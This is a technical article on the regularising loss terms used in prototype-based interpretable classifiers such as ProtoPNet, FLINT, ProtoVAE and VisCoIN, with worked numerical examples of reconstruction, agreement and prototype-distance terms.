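# Loss terms in prototype-based interpretable classifiers: fidelity, conciseness, entropy and diversity

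## How a prototype classifier works and where the extra loss terms enter

A prototype-based classifier is a neural network that classifies an input by comparing it with a small set of learned examples, or parts of examples, called prototypes. These comparisons also explain the classification. A user can see why the network labelled a photograph "woodpecker" by looking at which prototypes the photograph resembled and how much each resemblance added to the score. Most work in the field concerns images, but there are versions for medical tables, videos, geospatial data and text.

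Prototype classifiers come from case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by reference to similar past ones. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to deep learning, with each prototype representing a whole image. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) instead used prototypes that represent parts of images, such as a bird's head or wing. Most later designs are modeled on its network, ProtoPNet.

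A prototype classifier can be accurate even when its prototypes resemble nothing in the data, are near copies of one another, or all contribute a little to every prediction. Designers therefore add regularisers, which are extra terms that each favour some property other than accuracy, to the loss (the quantity that training minimises).

### One image, step by step

An encoder, usually a convolutional network, first turns the image into vectors of numbers. The space of these vectors is the latent space. ProtoPNet's encoder turns a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, each describing one patch of the picture, and a prototype is one more vector of the same length. For every prototype the network finds the closest patch and converts the distance into a similarity score:

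$$s_j = \max_{z}\ \log\frac{\|z-p_j\|_2^2+1}{\|z-p_j\|_2^2+\varepsilon}$$

Here $z$ runs over the patch vectors of the image, $p_j$ is the prototype, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the ratio finite. The score grows as the nearest patch gets closer to the prototype.

In an invented example, a network has two classes, woodpecker and sparrow, two prototypes per class, a two-dimensional latent space, and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The encoder turns a photograph of a woodpecker into two patch vectors, (0.9, 0.2) for the head and (0.3, 0.8) for the wing.

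| Prototype | Vector | Squared distance to nearest patch | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker head | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.01 | 3.92 |
| Woodpecker wing | (0.3, 0.6) | 0.04 | 3.03 |
| Sparrow head | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.16 | 1.92 |
| Sparrow wing | (0.0, 0.4) | 0.25 | 1.57 |

A linear layer then weighs the similarities. Chen and colleagues start with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and any other class. The woodpecker score is therefore 3.92 + 3.03 − 0.5 × (1.92 + 1.57), or about 5.2, and the sparrow score comes out at about 0. These raw class scores are the logits. The softmax function turns logits $a_k$ into probabilities that sum to one:

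$$\hat y_k = \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_{k'} e^{a_{k'}}}$$

The result is 0.995 for woodpecker and 0.005 for sparrow. A real case has the same form but has more rows. For one test photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, Chen and colleagues report similarities of 6.499 to a prototypical head of that species and 4.392 to a prototypical wing.

The earlier network of Li and colleagues instead encodes the whole image as one vector and passes the squared distances directly to the linear layer, whose weights it learns. The signs of the weights therefore flip. A prototype that looks like a 6 has a strongly negative weight towards class 6, so a large distance lowers the score for 6. For one handwritten 6, the three prototypes that look like a 6 lay at distances 0.15, 0.29 and 0.41, and the other twelve at 0.70 or more. The three have weights of about −11 towards class 6, but at such short distances they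 lowered its score only a little. The prototypes for the other digits lowered those digits' scores much more, and the predicted probability of a 6 was 99.99%.

Most variants since then keep this structure. *This Looks Better than That* (Willard, Mokel and colleagues, 2024) describes ProtoPNet and its descendants as having an embedding layer, a prototype layer and a prediction head. Some descendants measure the angle between vectors instead of the distance, and some replace the linear layer with a decision tree.

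People need a picture to interpret a prototype vector. Li and colleagues train a decoder, a second network that turns latent vectors back into images, and run each prototype through it. Chen and colleagues found that such a decoder gave unrealistic pictures for natural photographs, so they use projection instead, which replaces each prototype with the nearest latent patch from a training image of its class.

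### Cross-entropy, the L1 norm and entropy

Nearly every objective in this field contains cross-entropy, and some also use the L1 norm or entropy. Cross-entropy is the standard classification loss. It is the average, over the $n$ training examples, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class $y_i$:

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \hat y_{y_i}(x_i)$$

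The woodpecker above contributes −log 0.9945, or 0.0055. A probability of 0.5 for the true class would contribute 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 would contribute 4.6.

The L1 norm of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries:

$$\|v\|_1 = \sum_j |v_j|$$

The vector (3, 0, −1) has an L1 norm of 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. An L1 penalty pushes small entries toward zero as strongly as large ones, so it tends to make unneeded entries exactly zero. A penalty on squared entries pushes less as an entry shrinks, so it tends to leave many small nonzero values.

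Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. Similarity scores are not probabilities, so the usual step is to apply softmax to them first:

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = -\sum_j q_j\log q_j,\qquad q_j = \frac{e^{v_j}}{\sum_{j'} e^{v_{j'}}}$$

This softmax entropy is near 0 when one score is much larger than the rest and reaches its maximum, $\log J$, when all $J$ scores are equal. The four similarities in the woodpecker example have an entropy of 1.02, against a maximum of 1.39. By this measure, the explanation is fairly spread out, even though the prediction is close to certain.

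### The general objective

Nearly all of these networks minimise a sum of the same shape:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE} + \sum_{r}\lambda_r R_r$$

Each $R_r$ is a regulariser and each $\lambda_r$ is its loss weight, a number the designer sets before training. Li and colleagues use three regularisers, each with weight 0.05 in their digit experiment. Chen and colleagues use two while training the encoder and prototypes: a cluster term that pulls images towards prototypes of their own class, and a separation term that pushes them away from prototypes of other classes. In a later stage, they freeze everything except the linear layer and add an L1 penalty on the weights that link prototypes to classes other than their own.

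Later objectives mostly recombine these terms. *Interpretable and Trustworthy Deepfake Detection via Dynamic Prototypes* (Trinh, Tsang and colleagues, 2020) adds a diversity term to the cluster and separation terms, as does *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026). *ProtoPointNet* (2026), a classifier for three-dimensional dental scans, uses all three and adds a coverage term, which penalises any prototype that lies far from all examples of its class in a training batch. *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data* (2026) uses only cross-entropy, a diversity term and an L1 penalty on the input features that each part draws on.

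Training follows the gradient of the whole sum, so a regulariser changes the network wherever the weighted fall in $R_r$ outweighs the rise in the other terms. The gradient usually reaches the encoder as well as the prototypes, so the distance between a prototype and the data can shrink because either the prototype or the encoding of the data changed.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives the general objective as a loss plus a constant times an interpretability penalty, and also allows hard constraints. The constant sets the trade-off between accuracy and the penalty. A hard constraint holds for every network that training can reach, whereas a penalty only raises the loss when the constraint is violated. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) derives its penalties from exact constraints but acknowledges that, as loss terms, they encourage the desired properties locally and do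 not guarantee them.

### Why cross-entropy is not enough

Cross-entropy depends on the prototypes only through the class probabilities, so it doesn't ensure that a prototype resembles real data. For example, suppose the latent space has one dimension, and images of class A encode to 1 and images of class B to −1. Each class has one prototype, and the logits are minus the squared distances to the prototypes, which is the simplest case that Li and colleagues describe. Prototypes placed exactly on the data, at 1 and −1, give an image of class A logits of 0 and −4 and a cross-entropy of 0.018. Prototypes at 10 and −10, far from any image, give it logits of −81 and −121 and a lower cross-entropy, practically zero.

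Li and colleagues saw this in practice with a network that sorts pictures of cars by viewing angle. When they removed the two terms that tie prototypes to training examples, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images. When they removed only the term that requires every training example to have a prototype nearby, some prototypes came out similar to one another.

The second failure also follows from the arithmetic. If a copy of the head prototype replaces the wing prototype in the woodpecker example, both prototypes score 3.92, the gap between the two class scores widens, and the image's cross-entropy falls from 0.0055 to 0.0015, so the duplicate improves the classification of this image. A photograph with the head hidden would favour keeping the wing prototype, so a varied training set discourages duplication somewhat, but it does not seem to prevent it. *Diverse by Design*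 (Lin and Wright, 2026) shows a ProtoPNet in which six of a class's ten prototypes represent nearly identical wing patterns.

In *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that cross-entropy leads to such duplication, which they call prototype collapse, if training runs long enough. They start from neural collapse, in which the feature vectors of a class shrink towards their common mean in the last phase of training. If all patches of all woodpeckers end up at one point, the best place for every woodpecker prototype is that same point. They add that a penalty on similar prototypes may help early on but be outweighed by the classification loss later, so they force the prototypes of a class to be at right angles to one another. The argument describes the limit of long training and makes the strong assumption that head patches and wing patches collapse to the same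 point. Lin and Wright's findings do fit its account of the direction in which cross-entropy pushes prototypes.

Cross-entropy also does not penalize long explanations. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species, and at the start of training all 2,000 have a non-zero weight in every class score. Shortening an explanation usually raises the cross-entropy. If the woodpecker network dropped its negative weights, each class score would be a sum of two similarities instead of four, and the cross-entropy of the image would rise from 0.0055 to 0.031. Training therefore favors the longer explanation unless another loss term offsets that rise.

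### Networks with an attribute dictionary

A closely related family of networks has no prototype vectors. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) describes a classifier that scores an input on a handful of learned concepts and sums the scores, weighted by coefficients that depend on the input. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2020) divides the work between two models that train together. Its system, FLINT, has a predictor, an interpreter and a decoder.

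The predictor $f$ is an ordinary deep classifier, and its output is the prediction. The interpreter $g$ reads one or two of the later hidden layers of $f$. A small network $\Psi$, about three layers deep, turns those hidden values into $J$ non-negative numbers $\phi_1(x),\dots,\phi_J(x)$. Each $\phi_j$ is an attribute function: a learned score for how strongly the input shows some pattern. FLINT has 25 of them for handwritten digits and 36 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A linear layer and softmax then turn the scores into class probabilities:

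$$g(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W^{\top}\Phi(x)\big),\qquad \Phi(x) = (\phi_1(x),\dots,\phi_J(x))$$

The decoder $d$ is trained to reconstruct the input from the same $J$ scores, so that the scores carry information about the image as well as the class. The interpretability part of the loss has one weighted term for agreement between $g$ and $f$, one for the decoder's reconstruction error, and one that combines conciseness with diversity.

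An explanation from FLINT is a short list of attributes. An attribute's contribution is its score times its weight for the predicted class, and its relevance is that contribution divided by the largest absolute contribution. Suppose three attributes score 2.0, 0.1 and 1.0 on a drawing of a dog, and their weights for "dog" are 1.5, 2.0 and −0.3. Their contributions are 3.0, 0.2 and −0.3, and their relevances are 1, 0.07 and −0.1. With a relevance threshold of 0.2, the explanation contains only the first attribute.

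FLINT's linear layer plays the same role as ProtoPNet's but takes attribute scores instead of similarities, so many regularisers carry over from one family to the other. However, FLINT's prediction comes from $f$ and its explanation from $g$, so the two can differ. This cannot happen in ProtoPNet, where the comparisons that explain the prediction also produce it. Parekh and colleagues note that using $g$ as the final classifier would remove the gap. They also describe the opposite arrangement, in which $f$ is an existing, fixed network and only the interpreter and decoder are trained.

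FLINT's attributes are functions, not prototypes in the strict sense, because the network stores no vector of a typical example to compare with the input. To show what an attribute responds to, Parekh and colleagues pick the three training images of a class that activate it most. They then start from a dimmed copy of each image and optimise the pixels to raise the activation further, which brings out the pattern. Their overview of the field lists FLINT under learned concepts and the network of Li and colleagues under prototypes. The terms can still be confusing, because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call the training examples that most strongly activate a concept its prototypes. The images shown beside a FLINT attribute are chosen after training as evidence of what the function responds to, whereas a projected ProtoPNet prototype is used to compute every prediction.

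### Which terms serve which property

"Fidelity" has at least three meanings in this literature. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use it to mean that the concept scores preserve the relevant information in the input, and they train for it by reconstruction. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) uses it to mean how accurately an interpretable model imitates a black-box predictor. *Learning to Explain* (2025), which trains a prototype network to reproduce the classifications of a large language model, uses it in the same sense. Trinh and colleagues use it for prototypes that lie close to patches of the training videos. *From Confusion to Clarity* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) adds a fourth variant, which measures how often the model gives the same output for an input and for the decoded prototype that represents it.

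A high "fidelity" in one paper is therefore no evidence of a high "fidelity" in another. We can avoid this confusion by calling reconstruction "input fidelity", agreement with a predictor "output fidelity", and the sense used by Trinh and colleagues "closeness to training data". Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use "diversity" to mean that a few non-overlapping concepts suffice to represent an input. They enforce it through sparsity, so it falls partly under conciseness in the table below.

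| Property | Terms meant to secure it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Input fidelity | Reconstruction error of a decoder | Li and colleagues; Parekh and colleagues |
| Output fidelity | Cross-entropy between the outputs of interpreter and predictor | Parekh and colleagues; *Learning to Explain* |
| Closeness to training data | Distance from prototypes to examples and from examples to prototypes; cluster term; projection (a replacement step, not a loss term) | Li and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |
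| Distinct classes | Separation term | Chen and colleagues; Trinh and colleagues |
| Conciseness | L1 norm of weights or scores; low softmax entropy for each input | Chen and colleagues; Parekh and colleagues |
| Diversity: different prototypes | Penalty on pairs of prototypes that are too similar | Trinh and colleagues; *ProtoPointNet* |
| Diversity: all prototypes in use | Coverage term; high softmax entropy of the average scores over a batch | *ProtoPointNet*; Parekh and colleagues |

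## Fidelity terms: reconstructing the input and agreeing with the predictor

Training on cross-entropy alone tends to remove information from the latent code that does not help separate the classes. Schneider and Vlachos (2022), in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, measured this effect by freezing a classifier and training a decoder to rebuild the input image from one of the classifier's layers. The reconstruction error was 5.4 when the classifier's weights were random, 6.6 after four epochs (passes through the data) of classification training, and 6.1 after 64 epochs. With an encoder of the same design trained for reconstruction, the error was 3.3.

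An explanation can only use information that the encoder keeps in its code. An input-fidelity term therefore adds the decoder's reconstruction error to the training loss, so the encoder has to keep enough information to rebuild the image. Output fidelity, or agreement with the predictor, matters only when one network explains another, as in FLINT.

### Reconstruction error in Li and colleagues' network and in FLINT

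Both systems penalise the squared difference between an image and its reconstruction. With $e$ for the encoder and $d$ for the decoder, the term of Li and colleagues is

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|d(e(x_i))-x_i\|_2^2$$

FLINT reconstructs from the attribute scores instead of a latent code, and sums over the examples instead of averaging:

$$\mathcal{L}_{if} = \sum_{x}\big(d(\Phi(x))-x\big)^2$$

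Li and colleagues use the decoder to draw the prototypes. It rebuilds each 784-pixel digit from only 40 numbers, and they report an average squared error of 4.22 per training digit. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the typical error is about 0.07 per pixel, small enough for the digit to look sharp.

However, the reconstruction term trains the decoder only on encoded images, not on prototypes, so a prototype far from every encoded image may decode to anything. Li and colleagues use a separate term to keep each prototype near an encoded image, where a continuous decoder should produce a similar picture.

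Even with a good decoder, we also can't tell why a detail is missing. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, the decoded prototypes lack stripes and texture, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the network relies on the outline. But the decoder itself may have lost the stripes. To separate the two causes, Schneider and Vlachos train an ordinary autoencoder of the same architecture as a reference, and attribute to the classifier only the losses that the reference does not share. On Fashion-MNIST the reference also lost fine texture, so missing stripes are weak evidence about what a classifier uses. Grey tones were better evidence, since the reference kept them and the reconstruction from the classifier did not.

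In FLINT the decoder matters mostly during training, when it pushes the attribute scores to encode more than the class. Suppose that half of all handwritten sevens have a crossbar, and that every attribute score depends only on the class. The decoder then receives the same scores for every seven. It minimizes the squared error by outputting mid-grey, 0.5, for the crossbar pixels, which leaves an error of 0.25 per pixel. An attribute that responds to crossbars would remove that error, though it would not help classify sevens.

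The model also needs enough attributes to reconstruct the input well. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, Parekh and colleagues found a reconstruction loss of 0.058 with four attributes and 0.029 with 25. With only four, each attribute responded to patterns from many classes and was hard to interpret.

Parekh and colleagues also trained FLINT without the reconstruction term. Explanations stayed concise, but most attributes became much harder to understand, because the images that activated an attribute most, and the patterns that optimisation brought out in those images, no longer shared anything consistent. With the term on, only a few attributes had this problem. They judged this by eye without measuring it, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

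They add that the term favours consistent patterns but does not guarantee meaningful ones. This is expected, because a decoder can learn to undo any invertible mixing of the scores, so it can reconstruct an image equally well from scores that each blend several patterns.

The trained decoder can sometimes help with inspection. One can set a single score to zero, decode again, and see what changes. For two attributes that both responded to cats' faces, this test suggested that one mainly detected the left ear and the other the right. Parekh and colleagues warn that the method can fail when attributes are entangled.

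### Why ProtoPNet has no decoder

The grey crossbar also suggests why decoders reconstruct photographs poorly. When several images could have produced the same code, a decoder minimises squared error by outputting their average, and the average of many different photographs is a blur. Centred digits vary much less, so their average is less blurred.

Such unrealistic pictures led Chen and colleagues to use projection in ProtoPNet instead. They say that removing the decoder also made the network easier to train and improved its accuracy and explanations.

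The drawback is that a projected patch shows the original pixels, including detail the encoder discarded. A user who sees a yellow wing can't tell whether the network responds to the colour, the feather pattern or the outline, and no term in ProtoPNet's loss requires the encoding to preserve all three.

### ProtoVAE

*ProtoVAE* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2022) brought reconstruction back with a variational autoencoder. The encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each image. The network then samples a vector $z$ from the normal distribution with that mean and spread, and the decoder rebuilds the image from $z$. ProtoVAE uses ProtoPNet's similarity formula to compare $z$ with prototypes of whole images, and a linear layer turns the similarities into class scores. Each class has five or ten prototypes.

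The full loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{pred}+\mathcal{L}_{orth}+\mathcal{L}_{VAE}$$

The first is the usual cross-entropy. The second keeps the prototypes of a class apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{orth}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|\bar\Phi_k^{\top}\bar\Phi_k-I_M\|_F^2$$

The columns of $\bar\Phi_k$ are the $M$ prototypes of class $k$ minus their mean, $I_M$ is the identity matrix, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The term is small when the columns have length one and are nearly perpendicular. Its minimum is 1 per class. It cannot reach zero because subtracting the mean makes the columns sum to zero, so they cannot all be perpendicular.

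The third part contains the reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{VAE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\|x_i-\hat x_i\|^2+\sum_{j=1}^{M}w_{ij}\,D_{KL}\big(\mathcal N(\mu_i,\sigma_i)\,\|\,\mathcal N(\phi_{y_ij},I)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat x_i$ is the reconstruction, $\phi_{y_ij}$ is the $j$-th prototype of the image's true class, and $w_{ij}$ is the image's similarity to that prototype divided by its total similarity to all prototypes of the class. (The supplement prints a minus sign before the second term, but its own derivation requires a plus.)

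$D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For these normal distributions it equals

$$\tfrac12\sum_{t}\big(\sigma_t^2+(\mu_t-\phi_t)^2-1-\log\sigma_t^2\big)$$

where $t$ runs over the latent dimensions. If every spread is 1, an image whose mean lies at distance 2 from a prototype contributes 2. An image exactly on the prototype contributes nothing, unless its spread shrinks: with a spread of 0.1 in each of two dimensions the divergence is 3.6.

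The term therefore pulls images towards the prototypes of their class and keeps the random draws wide. The wide draws fill the region around each prototype and train the decoder there, which addresses the weakness in Li and colleagues' design.

Gautam and colleagues removed the terms in turn on MNIST:

| Loss | Accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Full loss | 99.4% |
| Without the orthogonality term | 99.2% |
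| Without the divergence term | 58.8% |
| Without both | 98.9% |

The network without the divergence term also produced poor prototypes. Accuracy recovers in the last row, where the orthogonality term is also removed, so the damage seems to come from using the orthogonality term without the divergence term. Perhaps the orthogonality term fixes the scale of the prototypes while nothing holds the encoded images to the same scale, but the experiment doesn't test this.

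A larger weight on reconstruction gave sharper prototypes. On QuickDraw, a set of simple sketches, the cat prototypes had visible whiskers when the weight was 100. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the prototypes remained blurry. Gautam and colleagues partly defend the blur, arguing that a prototype is meant to represent the average of some subset of a class. In their house-number data, the photographs often include neighbouring digits, but the decoded prototypes show only one digit. They concede that the quality of the decoder limits the quality of such explanations.

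### FLINT's agreement term

FLINT's other fidelity term compares the interpreter $g$ with the predictor $f$. As Parekh and colleagues print it, the term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{of}=-\sum_{x}\sum_{k}g_k(x)\log f_k(x)$$

where $g_k$ and $f_k$ are the probabilities that the two networks give to class $k$. They call this a cross-entropy, but the roles are the reverse of the usual ones. To train $g$ to copy $f$, one would normally put $f$ in front of the logarithm and $g$ inside it.

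The order of $f$ and $g$ matters. For a fixed $f$, the printed term is the average of $-\log f_k$ over the classes, weighted by the probabilities in $g$, so it is linear in $g$. It is smallest when $g$ puts all its probability on $f$'s top class, where $-\log f_k$ is lowest.

Suppose $f$ gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.51, 1.20 and 2.30, and the loss averages these using $g$'s probabilities as weights. The loss is 0.90 if $g$ copies $f$ exactly, but falls to 0.51 if $g$ puts all its probability on the first class. With $f$ and $g$ in the usual order, copying $f$ would minimize the loss, and putting all the probability on one class would make the loss infinite.

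Equivalently, the printed term is the divergence of $g$ from $f$ plus the entropy of $g$, so it rewards confidence in $g$ as well as agreement with $f$. This is fine if we only want the two networks to predict the same class, but it makes $g$'s probabilities a poor measure of how sure $f$ was.

In joint training, the gradient also reaches the predictor $f$. For a fixed interpreter $g$, the term is lowest when $f$ equals $g$, so training moves $f$ towards $g$. If both put all their probability on the same wrong class, the term is zero, and only the classification loss on $f$ corrects the mistake.

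### How often the two networks agree

Parekh and colleagues measure output fidelity as the share of test images on which $f$ and $g$ predict the same class. They compare FLINT with two methods that explain a predictor from outside. LIME fits a linear model around each input, and VIBI learns to select a few blocks of the image and approximate the predictor's output from those.

| Dataset | LIME | VIBI | FLINT | Lowest agreement possible given the accuracies of $f$ and $g$ |
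|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.6% | 96.6% | 98.7% | 97.2% |
| FashionMNIST | 67.3% | 88.4% | 91.5% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.5% | 65.5% | 93.2% | 68.5% |
| QuickDraw | 76.3% | 78.6% | 90.8% | 71.1% |

Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because LIME and VIBI treat the predictor as a black box while $g$ uses its hidden layers. The comparison mainly shows how much that access helps.

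The last column follows from the error rates. On MNIST, $f$ misclassifies 1.1% of the images and $g$ 1.7%, so they can differ on at most 2.8% and must agree on at least 97.2%, even if they work in completely different ways internally. The observed agreement of 98.7% is therefore almost uninformative. On CIFAR-10 the minimum agreement is much lower, and an agreement of 93.2% means that the networks also share many of their errors.

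Agreement stays high when $f$ is an existing network that FLINT cannot change, at 98.6%, 92.8%, 89.1% and 90.5% on the four datasets in the same order. The drop on CIFAR-10 might reflect the lack of joint training, but Parekh and colleagues also halved the weight of the agreement term in that run.

Agreement falls as the number of classes grows. On 200 species of birds, the interpreter's first choice matched the predictor's for 80.0% of photographs. The predictor's choice was among the interpreter's top five for 96.7%, and Parekh and colleagues argue that the attributes can still help to explain the predictor's choice in those cases.

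They also suggest treating disagreement between $f$ and $g$ as a warning. On QuickDraw, they looked for sketches that $f$ classified correctly but whose correct class was not in $g$'s top three, and found 141, or 0.7% of the test set. $f$ was right and $g$ wrong on only three of the apple sketches, and none of the three looked like an apple.

### Agreement and faithfulness

An interpreter $g$ can predict the same class as the predictor $f$ for different reasons. Suppose their shared hidden layers encode both a bird's beak and the water behind it. The last layers of $f$ might rely on the water while $g$ relies on the beak. As long as gulls appear over water, the two agree, even though the explanation "beak" is wrong about $f$. An image of a gull on a lawn would reveal the difference, but a test set that resembles the training set may contain few such images.

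High agreement can be a bad sign. If the attributes just copied $f$'s class scores, agreement would be perfect, but the explanation for the prediction "dog" would only repeat "dog". Parekh and colleagues saw something similar when $g$ used the output of the last convolutional block of a deep predictor. Each input activated a single attribute, and each attribute belonged to a single class.

They also varied the layer on QuickDraw. Agreement was 78.0% when $g$ took its input from the ninth convolutional layer, 85.6% with the thirteenth and 96.0% with the sixteenth. The reconstruction losses were 0.074, 0.073 and 0.081, respectively. The sixteenth layer gave the highest agreement but also the highest reconstruction loss, which is a good reason to report both numbers.

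In another test, they shuffled the attribute scores of each input, which cut $g$'s accuracy by 74 to 88 percentage points. This shows that $g$ depends on its attributes, but not that $f$ does.

Parekh and colleagues accept that FLINT cannot guarantee complete faithfulness, since $f$ and $g$ differ in their last part, but they argue that the shared layers make faithfulness high. Their remedy is to use $g$ as the classifier, which also makes the system smaller because the predictor's own last layers are no longer needed.

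That is a good answer for a new system, but it doesn't help someone who must explain a classifier already in use. It also turns the agreement term into a way of training $g$ with $f$ as its teacher. Agreement then doesn't measure the quality of an explanation, because $g$ explains its own predictions.

### Weighing reconstruction against classification

A decoder can serve both kinds of fidelity if its loss also asks whether the classifier recognises the reconstructed image. Schneider and Vlachos do this in ClaDec, which leaves the classifier $C$ fixed and trains only the decoder. For an image $X$ with true class $Y$ and reconstruction $\hat X$, the loss is

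$$(1-\alpha)\sum_i (X_i-\hat X_i)^2+\alpha\,\mathrm{Loss}\big(C(\hat X),Y\big)$$

At $\alpha=0$ the decoder only reconstructs, and at $\alpha=1$ it only produces images that $C$ classifies correctly. To test how much class information the images contain, Schneider and Vlachos trained a new classifier on the reconstructions and measured its accuracy. With VGG, a standard convolutional network, as the classifier to explain, they found:

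| $\alpha$ | Reconstruction error | Classification loss of $C$ on the reconstructions | Accuracy of the new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.49 | 4.4 | 88.2% |
| 0.9 | 8.35 | 0.75 | 90.1% |
| 0.999 | 25.4 | 0.03 | 90.3% |
| 1 | 285.5 | 0.0 | 90.3% |

At $\alpha=0.9$, the reconstruction error is only 11% higher than at $\alpha=0$, while the classification loss is 83% lower. Almost all of the gain in accuracy occurs by this point. At $\alpha=1$, the classification loss is low, but people can't recognise the images at all. A second architecture, ResNet, gave the same pattern. Between these extremes, the images look more like a standard example of their class as $\alpha$ increases. Handbag handles, for example, have many shapes at low $\alpha$ but are nearly uniform at high $\alpha$.

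For a misclassified image, the second term pushes the reconstruction towards the true class, not the class that $C$ predicted. This limits what the term can reveal about mistakes.

### Pretrained generators as decoders

A newer design keeps both ingredients and replaces the plain decoder with an image generator. Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2024), in *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models*, introduce VisCoIN, a successor to FLINT in which $g$ is the classifier. Its generator $G$ is a StyleGAN2, a network that turns latent vectors into realistic images. They train or download $G$ beforehand and then freeze it, since training a generator alongside the attributes is difficult. A small translator network learns to map the attribute scores to $G$'s latent vectors. With $\tilde x$ for the resulting image, the reconstruction loss is

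$$\|\tilde x-x\|_2^2+\|\tilde x-x\|_1+\beta\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(\tilde x,x)+\gamma\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(\tilde x),f(x)\big)$$

LPIPS is a perceptual distance that compares features a pretrained network extracts from the two images. The last term penalizes differences between the fixed predictor $f$'s outputs for the reconstruction and the original, so unlike ClaDec's term, it uses $f$'s own output as the target even where $f$ is wrong.

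On bird photographs, VisCoIN had a higher pixel error than FLINT (0.161 against 0.113) but a lower perceptual distance (0.545 against 0.712). The same pattern held for faces and cars. Squared error, which Li and colleagues and FLINT use for training, therefore gives FLINT's blurrier images the better score.

One can also use the generator to see directly what an attribute does, by multiplying its score by up to three or four, leaving the other scores unchanged, and looking at the new image. Doing this for one attribute enlarged the red eye of a bronzed cowbird, while for another it added both a squint and a beard to a face.

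Parekh and colleagues test faithfulness by setting the most relevant attributes to zero, decoding the result, and measuring how far $g$'s probability for the predicted class falls. With a relevance threshold of 0.1, the median fall on birds was 0.251 for VisCoIN and 0.004 for FLINT. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen attributes gave 0.034. On cars, the median fall was 0.161 for VisCoIN, 0.001 for FLINT and 0.035 for random attributes. On faces, VisCoIN and FLINT scored about the same.

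FLINT's poor numbers may partly reflect its decoder, because the test uses decoded images. If a blurry reconstruction already gives the predicted class a probability near zero, removing attributes can't lower it much further, however important they are. VisCoIN, by contrast, trains its reconstructions to keep $f$'s classification. A larger $\gamma$ improved its faithfulness score but worsened the perceptual similarity, much as a larger $\alpha$ does in ClaDec.

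Sharp pictures can also make the attributes seem to contain more information than they do, because a generator trained on birds can add plausible feathers that no score encodes. Parekh and colleagues also found that the attribute scores were not enough for good reconstructions with StyleGAN2, so they added a side branch of unconstrained features that is not used for classification. The attributes set nine of the generator's 14 latent vectors, and the side branch sets the other five, which mainly control the coarse layout and the finest detail.

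## Terms that tie prototypes to training examples and classes

Li and colleagues' decoder needs prototypes that lie near encoded images. ProtoPNet has no decoder, but it also needs nearby prototypes because replacing a prototype with a distant patch could change the network's predictions. Both designs therefore add loss terms that measure distances between prototypes and encoded training examples. ProtoPNet's terms also use class labels, so they can push the classes apart.

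### Li and colleagues' two distance terms

With $m$ prototypes $p_j$, $n$ training images $x_i$ and the encoder $e$, the two terms of Li and colleagues are

$$R_1=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min_{i}\|p_j-e(x_i)\|_2^2,\qquad R_2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j}\|e(x_i)-p_j\|_2^2$$

$R_1$ is the average squared distance from each prototype to its closest encoded image, so it is low when every prototype has some image nearby. $R_2$ is the average squared distance from each encoded image to its closest prototype, so it is low when every image has some prototype nearby.

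Either term can be zero while the other is large. Suppose three images encode to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 in a one-dimensional latent space. Prototypes at 0.1 and 0.2 make $R_1$ zero, but the third image is 0.7 from the nearest prototype, so $R_2$ is 0.49/3, or about 0.16. If we add prototypes at 0.9 and 5, $R_2$ falls to zero, but the prototype at 5 raises $R_1$ to 4.2.

Computing $R_1$ exactly requires searching the whole training set for every prototype at every step. Li and colleagues search only the current batch, which contains 250 of the 55,000 digit images. The closest image in a batch is usually farther away than the closest in the full set, so the term continues to move a prototype that already matches a training image exactly. Prototypes should therefore tend to settle where many images lie rather than on an outlier.

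Li and colleagues tested every combination of the two terms in an experiment on sorting cars by viewing angle. The training set has images of 169 cars from 11 angles each, and the network has 11 prototypes.

| Terms in the loss | Decoded prototypes |
|---|---|
| $R_1$ and $R_2$ | Recognisable cars, all in the same average colour |
| $R_2$ only | Do not look like real images |
| $R_1$ only | Some resemble one another, and parts of the data have no prototype |
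| Neither | Do not look like real images |

The way $R_2$ pulls prototypes towards images explains the second row. It pulls each prototype towards the average of all the codes nearest to it, and that average need not be the code of any image. $R_2$ does not pull a prototype that is not the nearest one to any image. The third row matches the calculation above, where two prototypes on neighbouring images satisfied $R_1$ but left the third image uncovered.

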